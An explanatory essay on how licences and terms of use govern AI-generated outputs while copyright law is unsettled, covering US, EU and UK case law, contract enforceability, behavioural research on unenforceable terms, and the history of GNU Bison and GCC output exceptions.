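# Licences and terms of use as a way to govern AI tools while the law on outputs is unsettled

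## What the law leaves open about AI outputs, and what a licence can change

An output is anything a generative AI tool produces at a user's request, such as text, software code, images or compiled programs. Legislatures wrote copyright law with human authors in mind, mostly before these tools existed, so a company that ships an AI-written program often cannot say who owns it, or whether anyone does. Developers and AI companies have responded with licences and terms of use. A licence is a permission to do what a right such as copyright would otherwise forbid. Terms of use are the contract a provider asks people to accept before they use a hosted service. Many of these documents contain an output clause, a sentence about who owns outputs or what people may do with them.

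The stakes are highest in software. In *AI has no copyright?*, the legal scholar Guadamuz (2026) collected estimates of how much code AI now writes. Google put the figure at 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and the estimate in one industry report was about half of all new code. Software licensing, company valuations and mergers all rest on the assumption that somebody holds copyright in the code. If AI works always lacked copyright, as is popularly believed, much of the industry's code would be in the public domain. Guadamuz thinks this belief is less well founded than it looks, partly because the famous cases behind it are all American.

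Arguments about AI and copyright often mix up four questions that have different answers. Does anyone hold copyright in the output? Does the output infringe an earlier work, or inherit that work's licence? Who is responsible for harm the output causes? Can the company that made the model restrict what people do with the output? An image can have no copyright of its own and still infringe someone else's, so answering one question does not settle the others.

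### Who holds copyright in an output

The leading American decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal. The judges concluded from the text of the Copyright Act of 1976 that an author must be human. The Act gives copyright to an author who can own property, generally protects the work for the author's life plus 70 years, allows the copyright to pass to a widow or children, and requires a signature to transfer it. It also treats machines as tools throughout.

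The holding is narrower than is often assumed. Thaler also argued that he was himself the author because he built and used the machine, but he had given up that argument before the agency, so the court did not consider it. The court added that its rule does not stop a person from claiming copyright in work made with the help of AI. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That leaves the ruling in place, but the justices remain free to take up human authorship in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal ruling, welcomed the result but expected it to have little practical effect. That is plausible because hardly anyone except Thaler wants to name a machine as the author.

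US law has settled that a machine cannot be an author, but how much a person must contribute to be one is much less settled. The fullest guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author, given the tools then generally available. The Office drew on joint authorship cases, in which a person who gives detailed directions but has no influence over how someone else carries them out is not an author.

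The U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with long instructions about light, fog and wood. The image included the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat. In the Office's view, even revising a prompt hundreds of times does not help a user claim copyright, because copyright does not reward effort and each new attempt only leaves the result to chance again.

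Copyright can cover human expression that a viewer can still see in the result. The Copyright Office registered an image called *Rose Enigma*, for which the artist had fed a hand-drawn illustration into an AI system, but limited the registration to the parts of the drawing still visible in the result. It also found that copyright covered the selection and arrangement of text and AI-made images in a comic book, but not the individual images. For software, this suggests that a programmer who accepts a generated function unchanged has no copyright in it, while one who substantially rewrites it has copyright in the rewriting. It also suggests that a large program can have copyright as a whole even if many of its parts have none. Companies seem to be planning on that basis. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes businesses that document their engineers'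 contributions, keep people involved in high-value projects and rely more on trade secrets.

The Office's view is not binding law. In *Thaler* the appeals court interpreted the statute for itself, and other courts can do the same with prompts. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree with the Office and told it that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado, may decide the point. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won first place at a state fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen argues that more than 600 prompts meet the originality requirement and that the tool is no different from a camera. The Office replies that copyright covers only the elements a human expressed. The suit was still pending in July 2026, when Romano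 Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. A user who gives a coding agent a goal and comes back hours later to a finished program has probably controlled less of the expression than Allen did, and the Office warned that more automation could strengthen its conclusion.

The European Union's copyright directives contain no rule on AI outputs. The general test comes from the Court of Justice, which held in *Infopaq* (2009) that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and in *Painer* (2011) that even a portrait photograph can qualify if the photographer made free and creative choices. National courts have to apply that test to prompts. A Prague court did so in 2023 and denied protection to an image from the generator DALL-E, because the claimant had not proved a creative contribution of his own and the court regarded the prompt as an idea. That is one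 first-instance judgment, and it does not rule out protection for a user who edits the output heavily.

Unlike the other countries' laws, the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 extends copyright to a work "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work's creation as its author. The law firm RPC, in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, takes this to mean, usually, the person who typed the prompt. That is plausible but not certain. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the programmer of an arcade pool game, not the player, had made the arrangements for its screen images. On that reasoning, an AI tool's developer could have a claim to its outputs. It is also unclear how a work without a human author can be original at all.

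Parliament may remove the problem by repealing section 9(3). The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* came out on 18 March 2026, and a post on the IPKat law blog, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, summarises its position as keeping the section under review with a preference for repeal. While the section remains in force, an output that nobody has edited may well have an owner in Britain, though it probably has none in the United States.

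### Infringement and harm

When deciding whether an AI output infringes someone else's work, American courts have mostly applied the usual test, which requires the claimant to show copying and substantial similarity. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in December 2025 a New York federal judge let claims that AI outputs infringe get past the first stage of litigation. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims against the publisher Hachette over book covers allegedly made with AI, because the artist had not shown substantial similarity.

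The same test determines whether an output inherits a licence. Suppose a tool generates a function that resembles code published under a copyleft licence, which requires derived works to carry the same licence. The licence matters only if the function copies expression that copyright covers. A suit by programmers over code assistants did not settle when that happens. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused in September to stretch a narrow provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act into a new kind of liability. The Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that a start-up's use of a rival's legal summaries to train its own research tool was not fair use. That ruling concerns training, and a court can find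 training unlawful without deciding who owns the outputs.

The clearest European decision on outputs so far came from a Munich court in November 2025. It found that ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts, and held OpenAI responsible for the copying rather than the users who had typed the prompts. An English court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* the same month but did not rule on outputs, because Getty had dropped that part of its copyright claim during the trial. The judge decided that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, which does not establish that the images it produces are lawful.

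Other kinds of harm, such as bad medical advice or a program that destroys data, fall under the general law of negligence and defective products. American courts are still working out whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a companion chatbot to go ahead, but did not decide whether the company was liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and voids any contract term that reduces the injured person's rights. Britain's older statute on defective products leaves the status of pure software unclear, but British businesses have long been unable to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. A licence can therefore change little for the person who gets hurt. Companies can still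 agree among themselves who will bear the cost, often through an indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's losses if a third party sues.

### Permission and agreement

The remaining question is whether a model's maker may restrict the use of its outputs. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) observe that AI companies probably own no rights in their models' outputs and may own none in the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Yet all the major companies impose restrictions, typically forbidding users to spread disinformation or build a competing model, for example. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, some providers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. Whether a provider could win depends on what kind of legal instrument the restriction is.

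A licence rests on a property right. A copyright holder can stop anyone from copying the work, and a licence gives permission to copy it. Anyone who copies outside that permission infringes, even if they never read the licence or agreed to it. But if there is no copyright, there is nothing to license and nobody needs permission to copy.

Because a contract rests on agreement, it can cover things that no property right covers, including the use of public-domain material, and it can bind people to pay money or keep secrets. But someone who receives the material from one of the parties has usually promised nothing, so the contract doesn't bind them. An opinion piece at IP Stars argues that over the past three years people have got their rights in AI outputs mainly from providers' terms rather than from copyright law, and that contract law covers all users and all uses. The first claim is largely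 right as a description of how providers and their users deal with each other. The second is too strong, because outputs also reach people who haven't agreed to the terms.

Most terms try to settle who owns outputs by assigning them to the user. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright and Generative AI* reports a study of 13 providers' terms in early 2023, nearly all of which did this. An assignment transfers only the rights the provider has, so it cannot create a copyright that the law withholds. It is still useful, because if a court later decided, on the reasoning of the arcade game case, that the developer was the author, the user would already hold whatever rights the developer had. Similarly, a waiver, by which a party gives up a claim it has or might have, binds that party whether or not the claim ever existed. A restriction, however, works only if a property right or an agreement supports it.

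### Conditions and promises: *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

Even where copyright plainly exists, breaking a licence term does not always infringe it. The result depends on whether the term is a condition, which limits the permission itself, or a promise, also called a covenant. Someone who copies without meeting a condition has no permission and infringes copyright, while someone who breaks a promise keeps the permission but owes damages for breach of contract.

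A dispute over model-train software made this distinction matter for free software. Robert Jacobsen led a group of volunteers who wrote a program for configuring the chips in model trains and released it free of charge under the Artistic License, an early open-source licence. The licence let anyone copy and modify the files "provided that" they kept certain notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product, left out the authors' names and the copyright notices, and did not describe its changes. Jacobsen asked for an injunction, but the trial court refused in 2007, reasoning that the licence gave broad permission to copy and that the attribution terms were mere promises.

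That left a volunteer project with almost no remedy, because contract damages normally compensate for lost money and Jacobsen had charged none. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, another US appeals court, rejected that reasoning. It noted that the licence described its terms as conditions and that "provided that" ordinarily creates a condition under California law. It also held that people who give software away have economic interests worth protecting, such as reputation and a growing base of contributors. Copying outside the terms could therefore be infringement. Jacobsen still did not get a quick injunction, because the trial court then found too little evidence of harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

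The wording of a licence matters, as drafters concluded, but only up to a point. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered players who used bots in the online game World of Warcraft against its terms. The court held that a breach infringes copyright only where the forbidden act touches one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting, which cheating at a game does not. A ban on using a model for surveillance might likewise fail to support an infringement claim in the Ninth Circuit, even if its drafter calls it a condition. The distinction between conditions and other terms hardly arises for an output without copyright, because there is no copyright to infringe.

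### Agreeing by click

Where there is no property right, the provider has to prove that the user agreed to the terms. American courts ask whether the provider gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the user did something that clearly showed assent. An "I agree" box next to a link to the terms is usually enough, even though almost nobody follows the link. Courts usually don't enforce terms when the user never had to see the notice. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused to bind people who had clicked a download button when the only reference to the licence was further down the page, out of view.

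A hosted chatbot or coding service can require every user to open an account and click to accept its terms. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, often passes from one website to another as files that include a licence text, so people who download a later copy may never click to accept anything. The licence still binds them if the weights are subject to copyright. Otherwise, the maker has to argue that including the licence text with the files was enough to form a contract.

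European law also accepts agreement by click. In *El Majdoub* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld a jurisdiction clause that a car dealer had accepted by ticking a box. But in the EU and the UK, a term that is unfair to consumers does not bind them, even if they clicked to accept it.

### Preemption

In the United States, federal copyright law can block enforcement of a valid agreement. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Congress decided what authors may control and for how long, so a state should not be able to grant a rival version of the same right.

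A contract not to copy resembles a copyright, and the appeals courts disagree about how much that matters. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on CD-ROM under terms that forbade commercial use. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not cover the listings but enforced the terms anyway, because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled against the lyrics site Genius in a dispute with Google. Genius did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade visitors to copy them commercially. The court held that the contract claim was in substance a copyright claim, so federal copyright law preempted, or overrode, it. As Henderson and Lemley note, the result can therefore depend on where the parties litigate. They also think that preemption puts many AI terms in doubt, especially bans on training rival models.

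Europe has no general doctrine of this kind, and one ruling points almost the opposite way. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from the airline's website, whose terms forbade it. The Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected the database, EU law's limits on such contracts did not apply, so the airline could restrict use by contract, subject to national law. A European provider with no copyright or database right in its outputs may therefore have more freedom to restrict their use by contract than a provider with such rights.

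### One function, from model maker to customer

Suppose a programmer at a payroll company asks a coding assistant for a function that converts working hours between time zones. The assistant belongs to a tool vendor, which rents the underlying model from the company that trained it.

In its commercial contract with the vendor, the model maker assigns its rights in outputs, if any, to the vendor, and the vendor promises not to use outputs to train a competing model. The maker may also require the vendor to impose the same terms on its own customers, a duty known as a flow-down. Those customers are not parties to this contract, so if the vendor fails to impose the terms, the maker has a claim against the vendor but probably not against anyone else.

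The payroll company or its programmer clicked to accept the vendor's terms. These may pass on rights in the output and repeat the ban on training, in which case the company has also promised to obey the ban, though normally to the vendor and not to the model maker. If the programmer accepts the generated function as it stands, the company probably has no US copyright in those lines. If the programmer restructures it, the company, as employer, owns the human changes, but a short function leaves little room for creative choice, so the copyright may be slight. In Britain the unchanged version may have copyright under section 9(3), and the assignments earlier in the chain of contracts help to show who owns it.

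The payroll company sells the finished program under a software licence, which is the only agreement its customers have made. The model maker's ban on training binds them only if the payroll company included it in that licence. The licence has real force over the program as a whole, because people wrote or arranged enough of it, but much less over the one function. A customer who posts those twenty lines on a public forum may have broken a promise of confidentiality, but a stranger who copies them from the forum has made no promise and, in the United States, probably needs no permission.

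The author of an older open-source library that the function resembles may also have an interest, though they don't appear in any of the contracts. If the function copies that author's expression, the author can sue the payroll company and perhaps its customers. The output clauses on ownership don't prevent this, because the author never agreed to them.

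## The argument that clear terms lower legal risk before courts rule

The payroll company has to decide whether to ship its program this month, and no court will rule on its time-zone function before then. Some developers and lawyers think explicit terms can provide much of the certainty that a ruling would. They argue that clear terms let users know what the author will and will not object to. If the author gives up a claim in the terms, users can hold the author to that. Because the terms are public, people who have never dealt with each other come to expect the same conduct. Companies and foundations then base their own procedures on the terms, which extends the rule to people who never read them.

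AI Commons' *Licensing & Policy* argues that institutions cannot wait years for courts and need permissions they can use before the law is settled. The project's slogan is "Silence is not a license." AI Commons drafts licences for AI models and training data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The project also focuses on training, and its slogan applies less well to outputs. If a generated function has no copyright, the lack of a licence does no legal harm, but the payroll company can't be sure that its function has none.

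### What the author will object to

A company that ships generated code mostly wants to know who might complain. The model's maker knows its own intentions better than any outside lawyer does, and it can easily state them. If it disclaims all rights in outputs in one sentence, no user has to guess whether it might claim them. A restriction can also help, because a firm that reads a ban on building rival models knows what to avoid, or what to negotiate before it signs.

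But readers can learn only the author's intentions from the text, and the owner of an older library may have quite different ones. Intentions also change. A company can rewrite its terms, run short of money or pass to a new owner with other plans. A statement is therefore much more useful if its author cannot take it back.

Estoppel, the main doctrine that can prevent this, stops a party from going back on a statement or promise when someone else has reasonably relied on it and would suffer from the reversal. Suppose a model maker announces that it will never claim rights in generated code, the payroll company ships the function to 200 customers, and the maker then sues for infringement. The company can produce the announcement, show that it relied on it when shipping the code, and prove what a recall would cost. A court would probably block the claim. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Petrella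 v. MGM* (2014) that estoppel can defeat a copyright claim completely where the owner misled the defendant about whether it would sue.

Reliance can be hard to prove. When Google built its Android system around parts of the Java programming language, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, which owned Java, congratulated Google on his blog. Oracle later bought Sun and sued Google in 2010. Two years later, a jury found that Sun's and Oracle's conduct would reasonably have led Google to think it needed no licence, but that Google had not proved it relied on that conduct. Google's estoppel defence failed, and it did not win the case until 2021, on fair use. An express waiver would have been a much firmer basis for reliance than a friendly blog post, but a firm using one should still keep a record that it read the waiver before releasing its product.

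English law gives a little less protection to those who rely on such a promise. Its courts traditionally allow this kind of estoppel only as a defence, and a party that has promised not to enforce its rights can sometimes start enforcing them again after reasonable notice. Careful drafters therefore make a waiver irrevocable and binding on whoever later acquires the company's rights.

Estoppel does nothing for the author of a restriction, so the second step of the argument supports waivers and permissions only.

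### Shared expectations

The third step is about people who have no legal relationship and draws on an idea from game theory. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that people can coordinate on because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it.

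In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law works partly by helping people coordinate. Two drivers who reach a junction together each want to go first, but they want even more to avoid a crash. A yield sign makes one outcome stand out, and each driver follows it because they expect the other to, even with no police in sight. The signal need not come from the state, since a bystander who directs traffic after an accident can have the same effect.

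A public licence can be a focal point for parties who mainly want to avoid a dispute. Most dealings between a model maker and its customers are of this kind, since both sides lose if they end up in court over a routine function. But a start-up that could save years of work by training on a rival's outputs gains by ignoring a ban on such training, even when everyone knows about the ban. The text file robots.txt has a similar history. Website owners have used it since 1994 to ask automated crawlers to stay off certain pages. Search engines generally respected it for decades, but by 2024 news outlets were reporting that some AI companies' crawlers ignored it.

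Informal rules can also survive real conflicts of interest. For *Order without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, handled damage by stray cattle. The legal rule varied across the county, and few residents knew it well. They mostly followed a norm that owners should control their animals and make good any damage, whatever the law said. Neighbours enforced it by gossiping, keeping a mental tally of favours owed and, against persistent offenders, threatening the cattle. Ellickson expected such norms to arise in close-knit groups, where people deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a bad neighbour. An open-source project is a bit like that, because its contributors may work together for years and its maintainers can refuse code from someone who breaks the rules. But the customers of a large chatbot service usually don't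 know one another, and most of them have little reputation to lose.

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, often hypothetical, that justifies a government's authority over its citizens. Developers who call a licence a social contract usually mean an informal public understanding of what a tool's makers and users may expect from each other. Unlike a legal contract, it includes people who never agreed to it. Those who break it risk criticism, a loss of contributors or a boycott, but no court judgment. The same document can be both a legal and a social contract. For example, a waiver of rights in outputs may bind its author in court and also show other toolmakers what users have come to regard as normal.

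### Six years of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The value of clear terms depends on the alternative, which is to wait for case law. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* gives an idea of how long that takes. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in judicial opinions. Ross wanted to sell a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, with questions based on thousands of headnotes.

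Thomson Reuters (2020) filed its complaint against Ross in a Delaware federal court on 6 May 2020. Ross shut its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge at first left fair use to a jury. In February 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, he changed his mind and held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026, almost six years and five months after the complaint and about five years after Ross went out of business.

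The case is not over. The appeal dealt only with whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. The court refused to rehear it on 2 December, and Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

The Third Circuit's ruling offers little guidance to a company that ships generated code. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. The decision may matter more later, since Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

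The case also shows a limit of clear statements. Thomson Reuters had registered its copyright in Westlaw's content, including the headnotes, and had disclaimed any copyright in the judges' opinions. Ross could hardly have misunderstood which material the company claimed. The parties disagreed about whether the law supported the claim and whether fair use excused the copying, and no statement by Thomson Reuters could have settled those questions. Terms can be written much faster than a court can set a precedent, but unlike a precedent, they don't apply to people who never accepted them.

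### Obedience without enforcement

Research on employment contracts suggests that terms can affect people's behaviour even when no court would enforce them. A non-compete clause forbids employees to join a competitor after they leave, and some American states, including California, refuse to enforce such clauses. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the labour force to compare states that enforce non-competes with states that don't. In both, workers with non-competes changed jobs less, and those who moved were more likely to go to a firm that did not compete with their old one.

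This is a correlation, and employers that use non-competes may differ from others in ways that also affect how often people leave. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr avoided this problem with a field experiment at two finance firms, randomising the wages and the non-compete clauses in about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short contracts. Removing the clause raised moves between competing employers by 36–52%. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended, so part of the effect may have come from the reminder. The experiment did not isolate clauses that a court would refuse to enforce, but its results make it much more likely that the survey pattern is causal.

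Mistaken beliefs about the law explain part of this. A review in Jotwell of later work by Prescott and Starr reports that about 70% of employees in states that do not enforce non-competes wrongly believe that their state does. In states that do enforce them, about 75% correctly believe so, which suggests that most people assume a signed clause is binding. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees whether their own clause was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and planned to do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decision about a new job.

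An experiment on leases more closely matches the choice between writing a term down and staying silent. For *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin (2019) recruited 397 Massachusetts residents online and had each read and sign one of three leases, which differed only on the landlord's liability for negligence. In the first, the landlord accepted liability, as state law requires. In the second, the landlord disclaimed it, which the law does not allow. The third did not mention it. Participants then imagined that rain had leaked through a roof the landlord had failed to mend for two months and damaged a television that would cost $200 to repair or $400 to replace.

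The law was the same for all three groups, but their plans differed. Of those whose lease accepted liability, 2% said they would simply pay for the damage themselves, compared with 16% of those whose lease was silent and 23% of those whose lease wrongly denied liability. The shares who planned to contact the landlord were 71%, 48% and 42%, respectively.

The gap between 2% and 16% is good evidence for the argument. A term that only restated the law made people far more willing to use rights they already had. An output clause confirming that users are free to sell what they generate could plausibly do the same for a cautious business, even if it doesn't improve the business's legal position.

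The 23% figure supports the opposite conclusion. The invalid clause led people to bear costs that the law put on someone else. In a second experiment, people given the invalid clause were also less likely to look up their rights online than people given a silent lease, and those who searched still tended to misjudge their position. Accurate information about tenants' rights reduced the effect considerably in a third experiment, though Furth-Matzkin doubts that people absorb such notices as well in real life. The difference between an invalid clause and silence was modest in the main sample (16% against 23%) but larger among participants who were renting at the time (9% against 20%).

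Non-competes cause the same harm. Prescott and Starr conclude that workers who wrongly believe their clause is enforceable probably pass up better jobs. AI terms could similarly lead a developer to drop a lawful product, or a researcher a lawful experiment, because of a ban that federal copyright law would preempt. Whoever drafted the ban gets most of the benefit of a valid one without having to defend it in court, which makes invalid terms tempting to write. In an earlier study, Furth-Matzkin found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of 70 Massachusetts leases. Obedience to a term is therefore not evidence that it is valid, and critics of one-sided terms can cite these experiments as readily as the terms' defenders can.

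### Terms that hardly anyone opens

The participants in the lease experiment had to read a contract, which software customers rarely do. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. The study tested the informed-minority hypothesis, which holds that a few careful buyers are enough to keep sellers from writing bad terms. So few people looked that the hypothesis seems doubtful for this market. Comparison shopping online is easy, so Bakos and colleagues think shoppers are deterred mainly by the effort of reading and understanding the text.

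Even if almost nobody opens the terms at first, they may still create expectations among strangers, partly because people who skip a contract when they sign it may read it once something goes wrong. In a survey that Furth-Matzkin cites, 51% of Massachusetts tenants who had experienced a rental problem said they had looked at their lease because of it. The recruiters in Cowgill and colleagues' study also seem to have learned about their clause late. Terms may therefore have little effect on ordinary use but a large effect on how people act in a dispute.

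The better reply is that institutions can read terms on behalf of their members. Bakos and colleagues studied retail shoppers, but an employer's legal department can read a coding tool's terms once and turn them into a rule for thousands of programmers. Some software foundations do something similar for their contributors. An engineer who follows the company's list of approved tools is acting on terms they have never seen. This fourth step of the argument largely answers the objection to the third for businesses and organised projects, but it helps much less with someone using a chatbot at home.

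Institutions don't always consider everyone's interests when they read or write terms, though. Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021) examined about 170,000 leases from Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019 in *Leases as Forms*. Landlords increasingly used shared forms drafted by non-profit landlord associations, and these were generally worse for tenants than the leases they replaced. The forms saved landlords drafting work but also helped spread unenforceable terms. A standard AI licence could spread a bad clause just as efficiently, particularly if only model makers write it.

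### What a waiver is worth to one firm

An invented example shows which risks a waiver can reduce. A firm ships a product that contains generated code and calculates its expected loss from each kind of claim by multiplying the claim's probability by its cost. A 1% chance of a $1 million claim by the model's maker gives an expected loss of $10,000. A 2% chance of a $1 million claim by a third party, such as the owner of an older program, gives $20,000. The firm also pays lawyers $15,000 to review both risks. The maker then publishes a clear and irrevocable waiver of all claims over outputs.

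| Expected cost | Without a waiver | With a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by the model's maker | $10,000 | $0 |
| Claims by third parties | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal review | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $45,000 | $25,000 |

The waiver saves the firm $20,000, half of it on legal advice. The firm would save that $10,000 even if the maker had never intended to sue. Its expected loss from a suit by the maker would then have been zero, but without the waiver it would still have paid lawyers to consider whether the maker might sue, which only the maker could establish cheaply.

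The waiver doesn't affect third-party claims, which now make up 80% of the remaining cost, up from 44%. The firm could reduce them by scanning its code for copied passages or by obtaining an indemnity. It could also increase them by treating the waiver as general clearance and dropping the last $5,000 of review. If copied code then slipped through and expected third-party losses rose to $30,000, the total would rise from $25,000 to $30,000, even after saving the $5,000.

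An invalid restriction can cost a firm more than the waiver saves. Suppose the maker's terms also contain an unenforceable ban on a lawful feature that would have earned the firm $50,000. If the firm obeys the ban, it loses two and a half times what it gained from the waiver, and the loss won't appear in its accounts.

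## How compiler licences settled the status of a tool's output

Free software projects published promises much like that waiver decades before anyone generated code with AI. Two of them are exceptions to the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. Richard Stallman wrote the GPL for the GNU Project, which set out to build a complete operating system that anyone may study, change and share. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which he founded, publishes the licence and owns the copyright in much of the project's code.

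People who used GNU's programming tools, which are under the GPL, to build proprietary software worried that the licence would also cover their products. Normally it doesn't. Under the *GNU General Public License version 3*, a tool's output is covered only if the output's own content makes it a covered work, which in practice means that it contains enough of the tool's code. The GNU Project's *The Copyright of the Output* applies this test to gperf, a small tool that generates lookup functions. gperf copies only about seven lines of itself into each output, too few to matter, so it needed no licence exception. The output also contains nearly all of the user's input file and normally takes that file's licence.

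### Bison and its skeleton

GNU Bison copies far more of its own code into its output. It writes parsers, the parts of programs that work out the structure of a text, such as which operation comes first in "2 + 3 × 4". The programmer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid sum, and attaches to the rules pieces of code, called actions, that do the adding and multiplying. Bison converts the rules into tables, combines the tables and actions with a ready-made parser from its own source code, called the skeleton, and writes the result to a file that the programmer compiles into the finished program. According to the GNU Project's *Conditions for Using Bison*, that file contains a verbatim copy of a sizeable piece of Bison, most of it unchanged from one grammar to the next.

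Users who feared that the GPL covered their programs were therefore right at first. Stallman (1995), in *Rewrite "Conditions for Using Bison"*, replaced a passage of the manual that had confirmed this. In the old passage, the project showed little sympathy for people who complained, since they did not plan to share their own work. It acknowledged that a change in the terms might one day persuade computer companies to adopt GNU, but it was in no hurry because it believed it could not withdraw a permission once given.

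Bison dropped the restriction on its output in version 1.24, released in May 1995. Stallman still thought that all software should be free, but the project had concluded that restricting Bison's output did little to achieve that. The restriction had never been a deliberate policy, but resulted from putting all of Bison's source code, including the skeleton, under the GPL. SPDX's *Bison exception 1.24*, an entry in a catalogue of standard licence texts, reproduces the notice that the parser files now carried: "you may use that output file without restriction."

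Only the skeleton for the standard type of C parser had the notice. Bison later gained skeletons for C++ and for a type of parser that can handle ambiguous grammars, and neither included it. In March 2005 a user noticed the gap and asked whether proprietary programs could use those parsers. One respondent guessed that the omission was an oversight. Hilfinger (2005), who had written one of the skeletons, recalled that it was deliberate, but now wanted the same terms for all of them. He found it strange that a GNU tool's output should be more strictly controlled than Microsoft Word's.

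The maintainers agreed the following year. After talking to Stallman, Eggert extended the permission to the other skeletons and rewrote it (*changes to special exception in Bison-generated parsers; 2.2 soon*, 2006). Users could now distribute a larger work containing the skeleton on any terms, unless that work was itself a parser generator that used the skeleton. This exclusion stopped competitors from using the skeleton in a proprietary rival to Bison. The new text also let anyone who modified or redistributed the skeleton remove the exception from their copy. Users therefore have to check the output file itself for the exception, which, according to the manual, is in a paragraph beginning "As a special exception".

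### GCC's code in a compiled program

A compiler translates source code into machine code that a processor can run. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) also adds some code of its own. For example, when a program divides one 64-bit number by another on a 32-bit processor, which has no single instruction for this, GCC inserts a call to a division routine in its runtime library, and the build copies that routine into the finished program. Kuhn (2009), in *Welcome (Finally!) to the GCC Runtime Library Exception*, regards the result as derived from both the programmer's source code and GCC's library. Kuhn explains that without an exception, the GPL would apply to every program compiled with GCC.

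Stallman saw the problem when he wrote the first version, and GCC has had exceptions since the late 1980s. The Free Software Foundation's *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ* explains that the FSF allowed them because forbidding proprietary use seemed likely to backfire, and because it did not want restrictions on a few small libraries to limit who could use the whole compiler.

AdaCore, which sells a GCC-based compiler for the Ada language, released a free edition in 2005 without the runtime library exception. Brenta (2005) explained to a user on a newsgroup that the compiler had always been under the GPL, which made no difference to the programs people compiled with it, but that the runtime library, parts of which ended up inside those programs, was now under the plain GPL too. GCC's own website still offered a version of the library with the exception, which added to the confusion.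 AdaCore dropped its free edition in 2022 in favour of a community version "with familiar licensing and without pure GPL run-times" (AdaCore, *A New Era For Ada/SPARK Open Source Community*, 2022).

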